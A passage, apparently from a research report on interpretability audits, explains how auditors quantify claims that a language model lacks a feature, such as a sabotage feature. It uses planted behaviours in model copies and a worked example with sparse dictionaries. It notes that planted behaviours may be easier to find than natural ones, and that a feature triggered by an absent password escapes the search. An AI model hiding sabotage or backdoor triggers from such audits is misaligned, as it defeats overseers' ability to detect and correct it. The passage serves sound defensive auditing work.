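| Unexplained error | The average, the error on the most important tokens, and the effect on the model's output |
| Prior | The conclusion under several priors, including one with many rare features |

Anthropic did much of the work described above on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and it warns that the final version may behave differently.

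For any claim that a feature is absent, the report should also estimate d, the chance that the search would have found it. Auditors can do this by training copies of the model with planted behaviours, as AuditBench does, and running the same search on them. With few trials, the estimate is very uncertain. For example, if 8 of 16 runs succeed and the prior on d is uniform, d probably lies between 0.28 and 0.72. If the prior probability of the feature was 10%, a search that finds nothing lowers it to between 3% and 7%. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, so the estimate of d may also be too high.

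For an imaginary model, a claim that meets this standard might read as follows. The auditors searched ten dictionaries at layer 20, each with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100, on 50 million tokens of coding transcripts and found no latent they could link to sabotage. Dictionaries with half or twice as many latents, and with an L0 of 50 or 200, gave the same result. The dictionaries left 12% of the variance unexplained, and replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions made its predictions slightly worse. The same search found half of the sabotage features that the auditors had planted in copies of the model. A reader who began with a 10% probability that the model has a sabotage feature that fires in such transcripts should lower it to about 5%, and one who began at 50% should lower it to about 33%. For a feature that fires only on a password absent from the transcripts, both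 readers should keep their original probability.
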